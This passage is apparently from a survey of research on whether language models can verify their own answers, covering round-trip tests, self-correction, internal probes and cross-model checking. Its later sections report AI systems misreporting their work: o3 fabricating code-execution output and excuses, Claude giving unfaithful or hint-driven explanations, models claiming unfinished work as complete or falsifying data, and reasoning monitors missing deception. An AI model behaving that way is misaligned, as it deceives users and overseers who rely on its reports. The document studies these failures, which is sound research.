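The assumption fails badly in both groups. Some overlap is natural because long or clumsy problems are harder for everyone, but the formula does not account for it.

A rough correction is possible. The four strongest models missed about 8% of the problems that the other twelve could read. If they also missed 8% of the sound problems that the other twelve could not read, all sixteen missed about 90 sound problems. The true number is probably higher, because the two groups are likely to fail on the same texts.

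That is still small beside the 18,038 problems for which the rule attributed the error to the writer. Even if 1,000 of them were sound, the writers' share of errors would fall only from 73.6% to about 70%. The main finding is safe, but the figure for GPT-5 is less secure because it rests on about 38 problems. A larger panel would probably have given a figure below 73.6%, since each extra reader is another chance to clear the writer. It is therefore odd that the study presents 73.6% as a minimum because smaller panels gave higher figures, up to 91.1%.

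The study seems to blame the writer wrongly in one of its own examples. Qwen3-32B had to express F + 8 + E, and it wrote about F flower bulbs in spring, 8 more flowers by summer and E extra flowers after that. Claude Haiku 4.5 returned D + 8 + E, and the study reports that all the readers confused F with D in this way. The study attributes the error to the writer putting F at the start of the sentence. But F is plainly there, and a person would have no trouble with it. A problem common to all the readers seems more likely. For instance, their instructions limited them to the letters on a list, so a wrong list could have caused this error.

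Shared failures also turn up in other work:

- Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how 1,000 pairs of sentences were related. All nine disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators on 51 pairs, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.
- Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models all failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A calculation that allowed for how often pairs of models fail together predicted only about 2%.
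- Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models and found that the more accurate ones made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

A panel's success is therefore stronger evidence than its failure. If another model recovers a long expression from the encoded text alone, the text almost certainly contains that expression. The encoding is the first thing to suspect when every model fails, but somebody still has to read it to confirm that it is at fault.

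### From a percentage to a word and back

In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) tested 19 models on a much shorter round trip. They gave a model a number from 0 to 100 and asked for a word or short phrase that described it as a probability. In a separate query, they gave the model its own phrase and asked for a number. If 70 became "likely" and "likely" became 75, the error was 5. They drew 30 numbers at random and ran each round trip five times, for 150 trials per model.

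An obvious standard of comparison is a model that answers at random, whose average error would be 33.3. But a model can beat that without using the starting number at all. Suppose it always gives the same answer, *c*. The starting number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, so the average error is:

(*c*² + (100 − *c*)²) ÷ 200

This is 50 if the model always answers 0 or 100, and 25 if it always answers 50. A model that answers at random uses every value of *c* equally often, which gives an average of 33.3. A model that turns every number into "equally likely", and "equally likely" into 50, therefore scores better than random guessing, even though its phrase conveys nothing about the number.

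All 19 models beat 33.3, but four failed to beat 25. The researchers also tested every model against chance by shuffling its final numbers among the starting numbers 5,000 times. If the answers have nothing to do with the starting numbers, many shuffles should do as well as the real pairing. The table shows the best model, the weakest of those that beat 25, and the four that did not:

| Model | Average error | Shuffles that did at least as well |
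|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.49 | under 0.01% |
| Gemma4 8B | 20.69 | under 0.01% |
| Qwen-14B | 26.31 | 0.01% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 26.77 | under 0.01% |
| Mistral-7B | 27.01 | 10.24% |
| Llama3-8B | 27.71 | 0.90% |

All 15 models that beat 25 also passed the shuffle test easily. Of the other four, Qwen-14B and GPT-5.4 nano clearly passed too. Llama3-8B was borderline, since it passed under the looser of the researchers' two corrections for running 19 tests but not under the stricter one. Only Mistral-7B's answers could not be told apart from chance.

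A model can do worse than a constant answer and still use the starting number. For example, a model that returned the exact number half the time and reversed the scale the other half, giving 10 for 90, would also have an average error of 25, but its answers would still show how far the original was from 50. GPT-5.4 nano may have done something like this. In another part of the study, it sometimes reversed the scale and once gave "impossible" a 90% chance.

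The four models' scores are too close to 25 to show that they were worse than a constant answer. With only 30 random numbers, always answering 50 could easily score two or three points above or below 25. The shuffle test may also be too lenient, because it appears to treat all 150 trials as independent, although each starting number is used in five trials that probably get similar answers. This matters little for GPT-5.5 but could matter for Llama3-8B.

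The researchers also calculated how much error comes from having few answers to choose from. A model that uses *k* evenly spaced answers perfectly still has an average error of 25 ÷ *k*. That is 25 for the constant model, which uses one answer, and 2.78 for a model that uses nine. GPT-5.4 used nine different numbers and had an average error of 5.02, so more than half of its error may have come from its small vocabulary rather than from inconsistency.

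Round trips through descriptions of code need a similar baseline to show how much of the score depends on the descriptions. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness* reports that Google's PaLM 2-S rebuilt 8.3% of programs from its own descriptions, and 8.5% when the researchers replaced each description with an uninformative "TODO: Implement". The descriptions added nothing, so the surrounding code must have been enough. DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter coding model scored 40.2% with its descriptions and about 10% without them, so most of its score depended on them.

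Even a score far better than the baseline shows only that a model agrees with itself. Petridis and colleagues separately asked the models what number each of eleven common probability words stood for and compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. On average, the models put "possible" at about 51 and people put it at about 37. A model that turns 51 into "possible" and "possible" back into 51 makes no error by the round-trip measure, but a person who reads the word may think the event is a good deal less likely.

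## Models marking their own answers (2023 to 2026)

A round trip tests an answer indirectly, by comparing two texts. A user can also ask the model directly whether its answer is right. Since 2023 researchers have disagreed about how far to trust the reply when the model has no program, reference answer or other outside help. Most of their experiments use quiz questions and mathematics instead of codes, but they measure how often a model approves right answers and how often it approves wrong ones, the two rates that determine how much evidence a "match" provides.

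### The dispute over self-correction

The best-known sceptical paper, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), came from Google DeepMind and the University of Illinois. It reported that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying to do so sometimes made their answers worse. Some earlier studies had found gains, but only by using the correct answers to guide the revision, as the QwQ experiment in RoundTripCodeEval later did.

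Self-checking might work because judging an answer can be easier than producing it. A satisfiability puzzle, for example, lists conditions such as "a is true or b is false" and asks for values that meet all of them. Finding those values may take many attempts, but checking a proposed set only requires testing it against each condition.

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, had five models answer questions and then revise their answers without help. On satisfiability puzzles, revision removed about two-thirds of the errors on average. On other tasks the results were mixed. The table gives percentages of all questions, for a set of hard reasoning tasks called BBEH and the expert-level questions of Humanity's Last Exam, both in multiple-choice form:

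| Model and task | Right at first | Repaired | Spoiled | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, satisfiability | 75.6% | 17.9% | 0% | 93.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH | 35.0% | 12.8% | 13.3% | 34.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Humanity's Last Exam | 11.0% | 11.0% | 8.5% | 13.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, Humanity's Last Exam | 13.5% | 15.0% | 8.5% | 20.0% |

Claude corrected nearly three-quarters of its wrong answers to the puzzles and changed none of its right answers to wrong ones. DeepSeek's score on Humanity's Last Exam also rose by a statistically significant amount, but only because the model had so many wrong answers to replace. It changed 63% of its right answers to wrong ones.

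Huang and colleagues' title is too sweeping for newer models, but a higher score after revision doesn't show that a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

### The same mistake under another name

Models may also be less likely to point out a mistake in their own reasoning than the same mistake elsewhere. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's reasoning and asked the model to check its work. In other versions, they also repeated the claim word for word as a message from the user, the output of a calculator or an entry in the model's stored memory.

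In ten of twelve model-task combinations, the most effective of these labels raised the rate at which the model explicitly rejected the claim by 23 to 93 percentage points. GPT-4o rejected 40% of the false claims in its own reasoning and 90% of those that seemed to come from the user. Llama 3.3 70B's rejection rate rose from 0% to 87% when the claim appeared in stored memory.

The labels explain only part of the gain. The researchers did not repeat the claim when it stayed in the model's own reasoning, but they did in every other version, which also showed the model exactly where to look. That helps a lot, because earlier research found that models can often repair an error once they know where it is. In a separate test on one model, Chen and colleagues attributed part of the gain to setting the claim apart from the surrounding text and part to the label. The samples were also small, with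 only 30 cases for each combination.

The models often reached the right final answer without mentioning the false claim, much as GPT-4 sometimes gave the right word after working out the wrong letters. Relabelling the claim therefore did more to make the models report errors than to improve their final answers. That is still useful to someone checking an encoded text for mistakes. Presenting the text as somebody else's work is easy and may make the model more likely to report them.

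### An internal signal of doubt

If a model approves a wrong answer, it may have no sign that anything is amiss, or it may have one that its reply doesn't convey. In April 2026 Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, looked for such a sign inside Google's Gemma 3 27B. They used 7,227 trivia questions and put each one to the model in three stages:

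1. The model gave a short answer without any reasoning and chose one of ten levels of confidence, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".
2. In a new prompt, the model saw the question with its own answer and replied Y or N to whether the answer was correct.
3. The model saw its verdict and gave what it now believed to be the correct answer.

Gemma was right 75.5% of the time at first and 79.2% at the end. At the second stage, it approved 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. Its approval therefore raised the probability that an answer was right only from 75.5% to about 82%. Its rejections were more informative, since about five in six rejected answers were wrong.

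The model always produced its most likely wording, so the improvement can't have come from randomly sampling a better second answer. But it may have come partly from additional reasoning, since the first prompt prohibited reasoning and the final answers often contained some.

The researchers then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. It read the activity at the line break just after the answer, before the model reached the request to verify, and tried to predict whether the model would reply Y or N. The scores below give the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen approved answer above a randomly chosen rejected one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

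| Predictor of the verdict | All answers | Wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|
| How likely the model found the answer's wording | 0.665 | 0.530 |
| Stated confidence | 0.800 | 0.703 |
| Outward signals combined | 0.908 | 0.715 |
| Probe | 0.986 | 0.958 |

On the full set of answers, the probe did better than the combined signals, even though those signals included whether the answer was right. Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model, gave similar results.

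Kumaran and colleagues conclude that a model judges an answer using something other than the signal that produced it. A model that always picks the answer it finds most likely could never reject that answer if it judged by the same signal. They compare this to a person who can't recall a name but recognises that a suggested name is wrong.

They also tested whether the model uses the activity at the line break. When they scrambled the model's representation of the answer, it almost lost the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the normal activity only at the line break recovered about 74% of that ability. Erasing the activity there in an otherwise normal run made no difference, apparently because the last token of the answer carries the same information.

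The probe was much worse at predicting whether a correction would succeed. Among wrong answers that Gemma changed, it scored 0.614, compared with 0.524 for stated confidence. The researchers emphasize this result, but 0.614 is not far above guessing.

### Its own errors and supplied ones

In a further experiment, the researchers gave Gemma wrong answers that GPT-4o had written for 1,929 of the questions, and described each as "the candidate's answer". Some were plausible, some were on the right topic but clearly wrong, and some had nothing to do with the question. The first row of the table comes from the main experiment:

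| Wrong answer | Gemma approved it | Gemma changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma's own | 68% | 49% |
| Hard: a plausible alternative | 31% | 75% |
| Easy: related but clearly wrong | 11% | 93% |
| Unrelated | 2% | 99% |

On the 1,929 questions alone, Gemma approved 59% of its own wrong answers, still nearly twice the rate at which it approved the plausible wrong answers GPT-4o had written.

This is not necessarily favouritism, because the two groups of questions differ. Gemma had got every question in the own-error group wrong, but had answered most of the others correctly before seeing the supplied wrong answer. A model that answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France can easily reject "Lyon". This difference probably also explains why Gemma's replacement answers were right 83% to 89% of the time when the wrong answer was supplied, but only about a third of the time when the error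 was its own. A fairer comparison would supply wrong answers only on questions that Gemma had got wrong.

Either way, the experiment supports Han's warning about testing checkers on artificial mistakes. Someone who tested Gemma only on unrelated wrong answers would conclude that it catches 98% of errors, even though it misses most of its own.

### Correctness or the model's opinion of it

The probe in this study was better at predicting the model's verdict than at predicting whether the answer was right. Its score had a correlation of 0.91 with the strength of the verdict but only 0.46 with correctness. Even so, Kumaran and colleagues write that the internal signal "contains more information about its own accuracy than it communicates". Research from July 2026 gives a reason to be careful about that claim.

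Most answers that a model believes are right are right, so a probe trained to separate right answers from wrong ones may learn to detect the model's belief instead of correctness. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, tested this with answers that the model had misjudged. Four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered questions on mathematics or the names of film actors, with eight attempts per question. Lu picked one right and one wrong answer to each question, asked the model whether it believed each was correct, and kept the questions where it was confident in both judgements. The resulting set included right answers that the model had rejected and wrong ones that it had endorsed.

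Lu built a simple probe from the average difference in activity between right and wrong answers, without using the models' judgements. A probe that detected correctness should rank rejected right answers above endorsed wrong ones. When Lu trained the probe on one subject and tested it on the other, it ranked the endorsed wrong answer higher between 57% and 87% of the time across all eight comparisons.

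Lu also separated the activity associated with each model's judgement from the activity associated with correctness. The judgement activity predicted judgements in the other subject, with scores from 0.57 to 0.93. The activity associated with correctness predicted correctness worse than guessing, with scores from 0.17 to 0.44.

The test is deliberately harsh. The model's judgement was wrong in every conflicting case, so any probe that tracked the judgement had to be wrong too. In ordinary use, where judgement and correctness usually agree, such a probe could still be right most of the time. Lu cautions that the selected cases don't show how often conflicts occur, and the study covers only fairly small models and simple probes. But users need a check to catch the wrong answers a model endorses. If a model wrongly judges that ILQGHVLW stands for FRIENDS, a probe that tracks that judgement will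 mark the answer correct.

### Judging itself, its relatives and strangers

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) at New York University asked whether another model judges answers better than the model that wrote them. They tested 37 freely downloadable models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on nine sets of problems. Their main comparison used 21 models from four families, including Llama 3 and Qwen3, that had been trained to follow instructions or to reason. Each model judged its own answers, those of other models in its family and those of models from other families.

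They measured the benefit as verifier gain:

verifier gain = share of approved answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

For Gemma on the trivia questions, this is about six percentage points (82 − 75.5). The formula gives the improvement from asking for new answers until the judge approves one, with no limit on attempts. In a trial with 144 pairs of models and up to ten attempts, it predicted the actual improvement well.

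Models gained least from judging their own answers, somewhat more from judging those of other models in the same family, and most from judging those of models in other families. Models that were better at solving the problems were also more likely to approve wrong answers from themselves or from others in their family. Across 108 pairs of models from different families, the judging model approved more wrong answers when the other model's solutions resembled its own.

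Part of this pattern may come from which answers the models had to judge. When a strong model checks its own answers, there are few errors to find, and those are ones it couldn't avoid making. When it checks answers from other families, some come from much weaker models, so there are more errors to catch. This can't easily explain the whole pattern, because the strong model's own family also included weak models, and checking that family's answers helped less than checking those of other families.

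Lu and colleagues suggest that the strongest models gained little from a separate check because they had already checked their work while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" or "wait" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of those from the DeepSeek family, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. These phrases are only weak evidence of checking. Strong models' errors may also be harder to fix. According to *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), Li found that weaker models correct a larger share of their own errors than stronger ones.

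A user with two models from different families is fairly clearly better off having one check the other's answer than having a model check its own. The errors that models share across companies limit how much this can help.

### Asking again and again

*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) studied repeated self-checking in eight models of 3 to 120 billion parameters, using problems in mathematics, science and common sense. Each model judged its own solution and stopped if it approved. Otherwise, it identified the first faulty step, rewrote the solution from there and judged the result, for up to ten rounds.

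Over successive rounds, the models flagged a growing share of the remaining wrong solutions but accepted a much smaller share of the right ones. Overall accuracy stayed between 70% and 87%, which hid the change.

This doesn't necessarily mean that the models' judgement got worse. Suppose a model accepts 89 of 100 correct solutions in the first round, and those 89 leave the process. If it rejects the other 11 again in the second round, its acceptance rate for correct solutions falls from 89% to zero, although its judgement hasn't changed. The correct solutions that remain after repeated rejection are the ones the model can't recognise. Han's calculation showed a similar effect for repeated approval, which leaves behind the errors that a checker can't see.

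The whole process still did more good than harm. It corrected 10.8% of the initially wrong solutions and spoiled 3.9% of the initially right ones. The models did far better when the researchers told them whether each solution was wrong, with gains of 15 to 31 percentage points. Those gains overstate the models' ability to correct errors, because a model that keeps being told it's wrong can reach the right answer to a multiple-choice question by elimination. But they do suggest that the models had more trouble noticing errors than correcting them.

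Samanta and colleagues also tried keeping the solution out of view for part of the check. The model wrote up to five questions about the facts and calculations that its solution relied on, then answered each one without seeing the solution. Finally, it compared the solution with those answers. The results for the first round, for three of the models and for all eight together, were:

| Model | Errors caught, solution in view | Errors caught, solution hidden | Right answers accepted, in view | Right answers accepted, hidden |
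|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 77% | 54% | 43% | 76% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 21% | 52% | 97% | 90% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 88% | 85% | 92% | 96% |
| All eight | 55% | 59% | 89% | 89% |

The average gain was small, but some models changed a lot, in opposite directions. Qwen had approved nearly everything, and hiding the solution made it much more critical. Llama had rejected more than half of its right answers, and the same change made it more lenient. OpenAI's GPT-OSS was already the best judge and hardly changed.

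Hiding the solution is like blinding a back-translator, and it has a similar weakness. The model could see the solution when it wrote its questions, so if it had misread the problem, it could ask the wrong questions and answer them all correctly.

### What carries over to a code

None of these experiments asked a model to check an encoding, so applying them to ciphers takes some inference. The trivia results probably carry over least, because a model can recognise that a name doesn't fit a question from what it learned about both in training. IULHQGV and ILQGHVLW are both nonsense, so to tell that the first is right and the second is wrong, the model has to apply the rule, either in writing or internally.

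Lu and colleagues found that judging helped most with mathematics and logic, including Sudoku and satisfiability puzzles. They contrast those puzzles with multiplying two matrices, where they see no shortcut for checking the result. (One does exist, which is to multiply both sides by a random column of numbers and compare the results, but it only helps if the model uses it.) A shift cipher is like the multiplication, because checking seven letters takes seven shifts, the same as encoding them. A model that slipped while encoding is therefore about as likely to slip while checking.

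In another respect, a cipher is more like the satisfiability puzzles that Claude revised so well, because it has an explicit rule and a checker can test each letter separately. A second pass could therefore catch occasional slips if the model writes out each pair of letters instead of giving a quick verdict, but it won't catch a misunderstanding of the rule.

The advantage of using a model from another family should also carry over when the errors are random slips, but it will be smaller when both models tend to replace an odd word with a likely one. The best models of late 2026 would make fewer errors on a short cipher than the much weaker models tested in most of the research on judging, so the exact approval rates are a poor guide to current models.

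### A good checker with the wrong thing to check

*Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) describes how giving a model a program to check its work can fail, even though software can check a code reliably. Yin built a system in which a DeepSeek model split a mathematics problem into parts and solved them, a program for exact algebra checked the results, and the model combined them into a final answer. The checker passed all 42 of Yin's test cases.

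On 20 problems, the complete system got 16, 15 and 13 right in three runs. The same model without the system got all 20 right every time.

The checker's algebra was correct, but in some cases the model had split the problem wrongly, so the checker verified the solution to a different problem. In others, the model changed the answer after the check, when it combined the parts. The model also sometimes chose the condition that the checker tested. In one problem, the right answer was both 0 and 2, and the model gave only 2. Substituting 2 satisfied the condition, so the checker approved the answer without looking for other values. A different check, which solved for all the values and compared them with the model's answer, caught the omission.

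The experiment is small and uses one model, and Yin wrote the 42 test cases. The system also started with a perfect score, so it could not improve. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that checking never helps, though it does provide good evidence that a reliable checker doesn't make the whole process reliable. Yin proposes grading a check by where its standard comes from, with the lowest grade for a standard the model declares for itself.

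The same failure is easy to produce with a cipher. A model might wrongly encode CAT as GEX by using a shift of four, then give a decoding program the same shift. The program would run correctly and return CAT, but it would have tested the model's rule instead of the user's. To test the encoding, the user must make sure the program receives the agreed shift and the exact text that will go to the recipient.

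## o3 reports running code that it never ran (2025)

Yin's algebra checker did run, even when it tested the wrong thing, but a model can also report checks by programs that never ran. In *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, published by the nonprofit research lab Transluce in April 2025, Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues tested an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 without giving it a tool for running code. The model often claimed to have run code anyway, and it defended the claim when users questioned it.

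### The lost prime number

In the best-known example, a user asked o3 for a random prime number. o3 supplied a large number, and the conversation then went roughly as follows:

1. When the user challenged the number, o3 replied that the statistical evidence for its being prime was overwhelming.
2. Pressed further, o3 claimed to have tested the number with SymPy, a mathematics library for the programming language Python. It displayed what looked like the program's output, complete with timings.
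3. The number was in fact divisible by 3. o3 blamed a mistake in typing it into the reply.
4. o3 insisted that it had generated a real prime but had lost it through a clipboard fault. It could not recover the prime because it had already closed the Python session.

The number in o3's reply is a multiple of 3, which anyone can check by adding up its digits and seeing whether 3 divides the sum. SymPy's primality test rejects large multiples of 3 almost at once, so it would have rejected this number.

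The typing error would explain that, since o3 could have tested one number and written down another. Arithmetic alone can't rule this out. A user would also have to know that o3 had no Python session to close, and an ordinary user may not know which tools a model has. The version of o3 that OpenAI released publicly could run Python, so such a claim will sometimes be true, which makes it harder to dismiss.

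### How often it happened, and why

Transluce collected more than 1,000 conversations, with people writing some of the prompts and AI agents writing others. It searched the transcripts with Docent, its software for finding patterns in model behaviour, and found 352 instances in which o3 gave detailed justifications for code it had supposedly run. In 71 transcripts, o3 claimed that it had run code on its own laptop, outside ChatGPT, and copied the numbers into its answer.

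These counts don't show how often this happens in ordinary use, because Transluce was looking for the behaviour and many of the prompts encouraged it. Comparing models is more informative. The earlier reasoning models o1 and o3-mini also claimed to have used code tools they didn't have, and OpenAI's reasoning models did so more often than its GPT models.

Transluce suggested several causes. Training that rewards only correct final answers may make a model more likely to guess than to report that it can't do something. Imagining a program's output may also help on some training tasks, and this behavior could carry over to conversations where no program exists. OpenAI's reasoning models also did not keep their hidden reasoning from one turn to the next. When a user asked o3 how it had found the number, o3 had access to its earlier answer but not to the reasoning behind it, so it had to reconstruct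 an explanation.

The lost reasoning can explain the later excuses but not a false claim in the first reply, when the reasoning was still available. The idea that training rewarded guessing has better support. In the system card for GPT-5, a safety report published with the model in August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that o3 sometimes made false claims about its actions, and that models may learn to trick fallible graders because successful attempts earn a high reward. OpenAI therefore gave GPT-5 tasks that were partly or entirely impossible, such as browsing with disabled tools, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them.

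### A description is not a record

The result of running a program can contradict what the model expected, but a description of a test that the model writes itself only has to be a plausible continuation of the conversation. Programmers who provide a large prime have usually tested it and often mention the test, so the model is likely to say it tested the number whether or not it did.

Extra detail in a model's report doesn't help much, because the model can invent a timing as easily as it can report a real one. Asking again doesn't help much either, since the answer is more text from the same model. If the model is equally likely to report a check whether or not it ran one, then by the odds formula for a "match", the report is no evidence that the check happened.

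This doesn't apply in the same way to steps that a model writes out before its answer. When DeepSeek's model spelled out a ROT13 message letter by letter, those letters were in its context and could influence the result. But a model that claims afterwards to have checked every letter may not have done so.

### Explanations of real calculations

A model can also misdescribe a calculation it did perform. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. They built a more readable approximation of the model's network, identified the parts that contributed to the answer, and tested their account by changing parts of the real network.

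Researchers found that Claude added 36 and 59 using two calculations in parallel. One estimated the sum at around 92, and the other worked out that it must end in 5, because 6 plus 9 does. Together these gave 95. But when the researchers asked Claude how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and then add the tens.

The explanation describes a correct way to add 36 and 59, which Claude had presumably learned from textbooks, but Claude had done the sum differently. Likewise, a model that says it moved each letter back three places may be describing how shift ciphers work in general.

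The same study includes an example closer to a false check. The researchers asked Claude for a calculation involving the cosine of a large number, which it could not work out unaided. In one version, the user said they had got 4 by hand. Claude gave 0.8 as an intermediate value to be multiplied by 5. The tracing showed that it had chosen 0.8 by working backwards from the user's 4, so the written steps only looked like an independent calculation confirming that answer. In another version, without the hint, Claude claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have.

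These are individual cases in a small, older model, and the researchers reported that their method gave a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases show that an explanation can differ from the calculation, but not how often it does.

Later work found that models have some access to their own internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (October 2025), Lindsey identified the pattern of activity that a concept produces in a model, added that pattern during an unrelated conversation and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time. When Lindsey added nothing, it did not report an injected thought.

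In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word such as "bread" into Claude's reply and asked whether Claude had meant to write it. Claude usually called it an accident. If Lindsey also added the pattern for "bread" to Claude's earlier internal activity, Claude more often accepted the word as intentional and sometimes made up a reason for it. Claude's answers therefore depended on more than the visible text, but a false internal signal could also produce a false explanation.

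This access is a reason not to dismiss every self-report, as is models' weak ability to recognise some of their own errors. But it is little help in checking a claim to have run code, because whether a program ran is a fact about a computer outside the network.

### Explaining an error after seeing the answer

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (October 2026) examines whether a model that explains its mistakes well also makes fewer of them. Brianne Lee, an independent researcher, gave six models three handwritten answers to the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" and asked them to match each to a writer aged 17, 28 or 45. The 17-year-old's answer was formal and cautious, and the 45-year-old's was about season tickets for ice hockey.

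In most sessions, Lee then revealed the ages and asked the model what had led to its choices. The table gives each model's accuracy and stated confidence when it received the texts with no background information. Its last column covers 603 explanations from that version of the task and two others:

| Model | Matches right | Average confidence | Explanations with "stereotype" or a related word |
|---|---|---|---|
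| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 18 of 96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 10 of 52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 16 of 114 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 5 of 113 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 2 of 114 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 68 of 114 |

Random guessing would get a third of the matches right. DeepSeek did worse on average, though the gap was too small to rule out chance. It was the most confident of the six, yet its explanations were by far the most self-critical. It often wrote that it had relied on stereotypes, such as treating enthusiasm for sport as a sign of youth.

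Lee concludes that how well a model diagnoses itself does not track how well it judges. This conclusion rests heavily on DeepSeek. The other five models showed the opposite pattern, with the three more accurate ones mentioning stereotypes more often than the two less accurate ones. The count includes any use of the word, whether or not the model was criticising itself, and the study used only three texts. But one clear exception is enough to show that a thoughtful explanation doesn't guarantee good judgement.

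DeepSeek's diagnosis may have been right, but it is weak evidence that DeepSeek could observe its own reasoning, because anyone who saw the wrong guesses beside the true ages could have written the same explanation. DeepSeek also could not learn from the diagnosis, since each session started afresh. Lee suggests testing whether a model does better on a second attempt in the same session.

While Lee was preparing the study, AI tools also fabricated a summary of a code review, silently altered an answer key and invented a quotation. Lee caught these errors by checking the work by hand.

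### Have false claims become rarer?

AI companies now measure some of this behaviour themselves. OpenAI counts a reply as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or the actions it took. The next table combines results for the reasoning versions of four models from the GPT-5 card and from OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that December:

| Situation | o3 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
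|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding task with a serious obstacle | 47% | 17% | 17.6% | 25.6% |
| Browsing tool that fails | 61% | 11% | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Question about a missing image | 87% | 9% | 34% | 54% or 89% |
| Sample of ChatGPT traffic | 4.8% | 2.1% | 7.7% | 1.6% |

The first two columns come from one card and the last two from the other, so comparisons within each pair are safer than comparisons between the pairs. GPT-5 did much better than o3 in every row. The results for GPT-5.2 are mixed. Some of its rise on coding tasks came from cases where the request didn't match the existing code and the model tried to write everything from scratch. OpenAI calls this arguably benign, since the model attempted the work.

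When an image was missing, GPT-5.2 made up an answer 89% of the time if the prompt had strict output requirements, such as giving only an integer, and 54% of the time if the requirements were looser. A user who asks for only the decoded phrase may similarly leave the model no room to report that it didn't check.

The traffic figures come from other models that read each model's reasoning and flag signs of deception. On a set of test conversations, the monitor for GPT-5 caught 84% of the deceptive replies, and 81% of the replies it flagged were deceptive. False alarms could make up a larger share of flagged replies in ordinary traffic, where deception is probably much rarer.

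Monitoring a model's reasoning can also miss deception in its reply. OpenAI's 2026 card for GPT-5.6 describes tests with unreliable tools. In these tests, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes planned in its reasoning to disclose the problem, but its final reply presented unverified work as complete. In simulated ChatGPT conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5.

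The next generation improved more. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a coding test that checks for false reports of completed actions, tool access and verification, among other things. GPT-6 Astra misrepresented its work a quarter as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. In an updated test where the search tool was unavailable, Astra failed to mention this 1.6% of the time, compared with 77.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

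OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty and ran both tests without its usual instructions against deception, so the rates should be lower in ordinary use. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning, so a monitor that reads the reasoning could miss some problems. This affects the search result less because that result depends on what Astra told the user.

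Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When asked follow-up questions, Astra still sometimes behaved somewhat like o3, repeating its false claims or withholding a correction.

Anthropic's results also suggest that false reports are becoming less common. According to Digital Applied (2026), a company that summarised Anthropic's June 2026 system card, Claude Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of its coding work in 4.6% of cases in one test, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the same card covers 886 sessions in which Anthropic's staff used Fable 5's sibling, Mythos 5. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) reports that the model's failures in those sessions included skipping checks that would have taken almost no effort and presenting guesses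 as facts. Anthropic later found Mythos 5.1 less likely than previous models to claim falsely that it had completed a task.

False claims of completed work seem to have become much rarer since o3, although not with every release. The companies ran most of these tests on their own models and changed the tests over time, so the figures don't form a single trend.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early attempt to train models to report when they have taken a shortcut or broken an instruction. Such an admission could be very useful, but the lack of one is informative only if the model usually admits the shortcuts it takes.

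### What a tool log can establish

A tool log would have settled the dispute over the prime number. The software that runs the code produces this log, which lists the code that ran, its input and its output. The user has to open the log in the program's interface, because a model can write text that looks like a log in its reply, as o3 did with the SymPy output.

Even when a log is genuine, the model may have checked the wrong text. Suppose a model encodes FRIENDS as ILQGHVLW and reports that it verified the result in Python. The log might show a program moving IULHQGV back three places and returning FRIENDS. That output is correct, but IULHQGV is not the text in the reply. This can happen if the model corrects the text while retyping it for the tool. To catch the mismatch, the user has to compare the input in the log with the message, character by character, or copy the message directly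 into a decoder.

A model may also use a tool in a way that gives a false impression of its work. OpenAI tests for one such deceptive behaviour, which it found in GPT-5.1 and calls "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". A log entry for the calculator would show that the model had used a tool, but not that it had consulted any sources.

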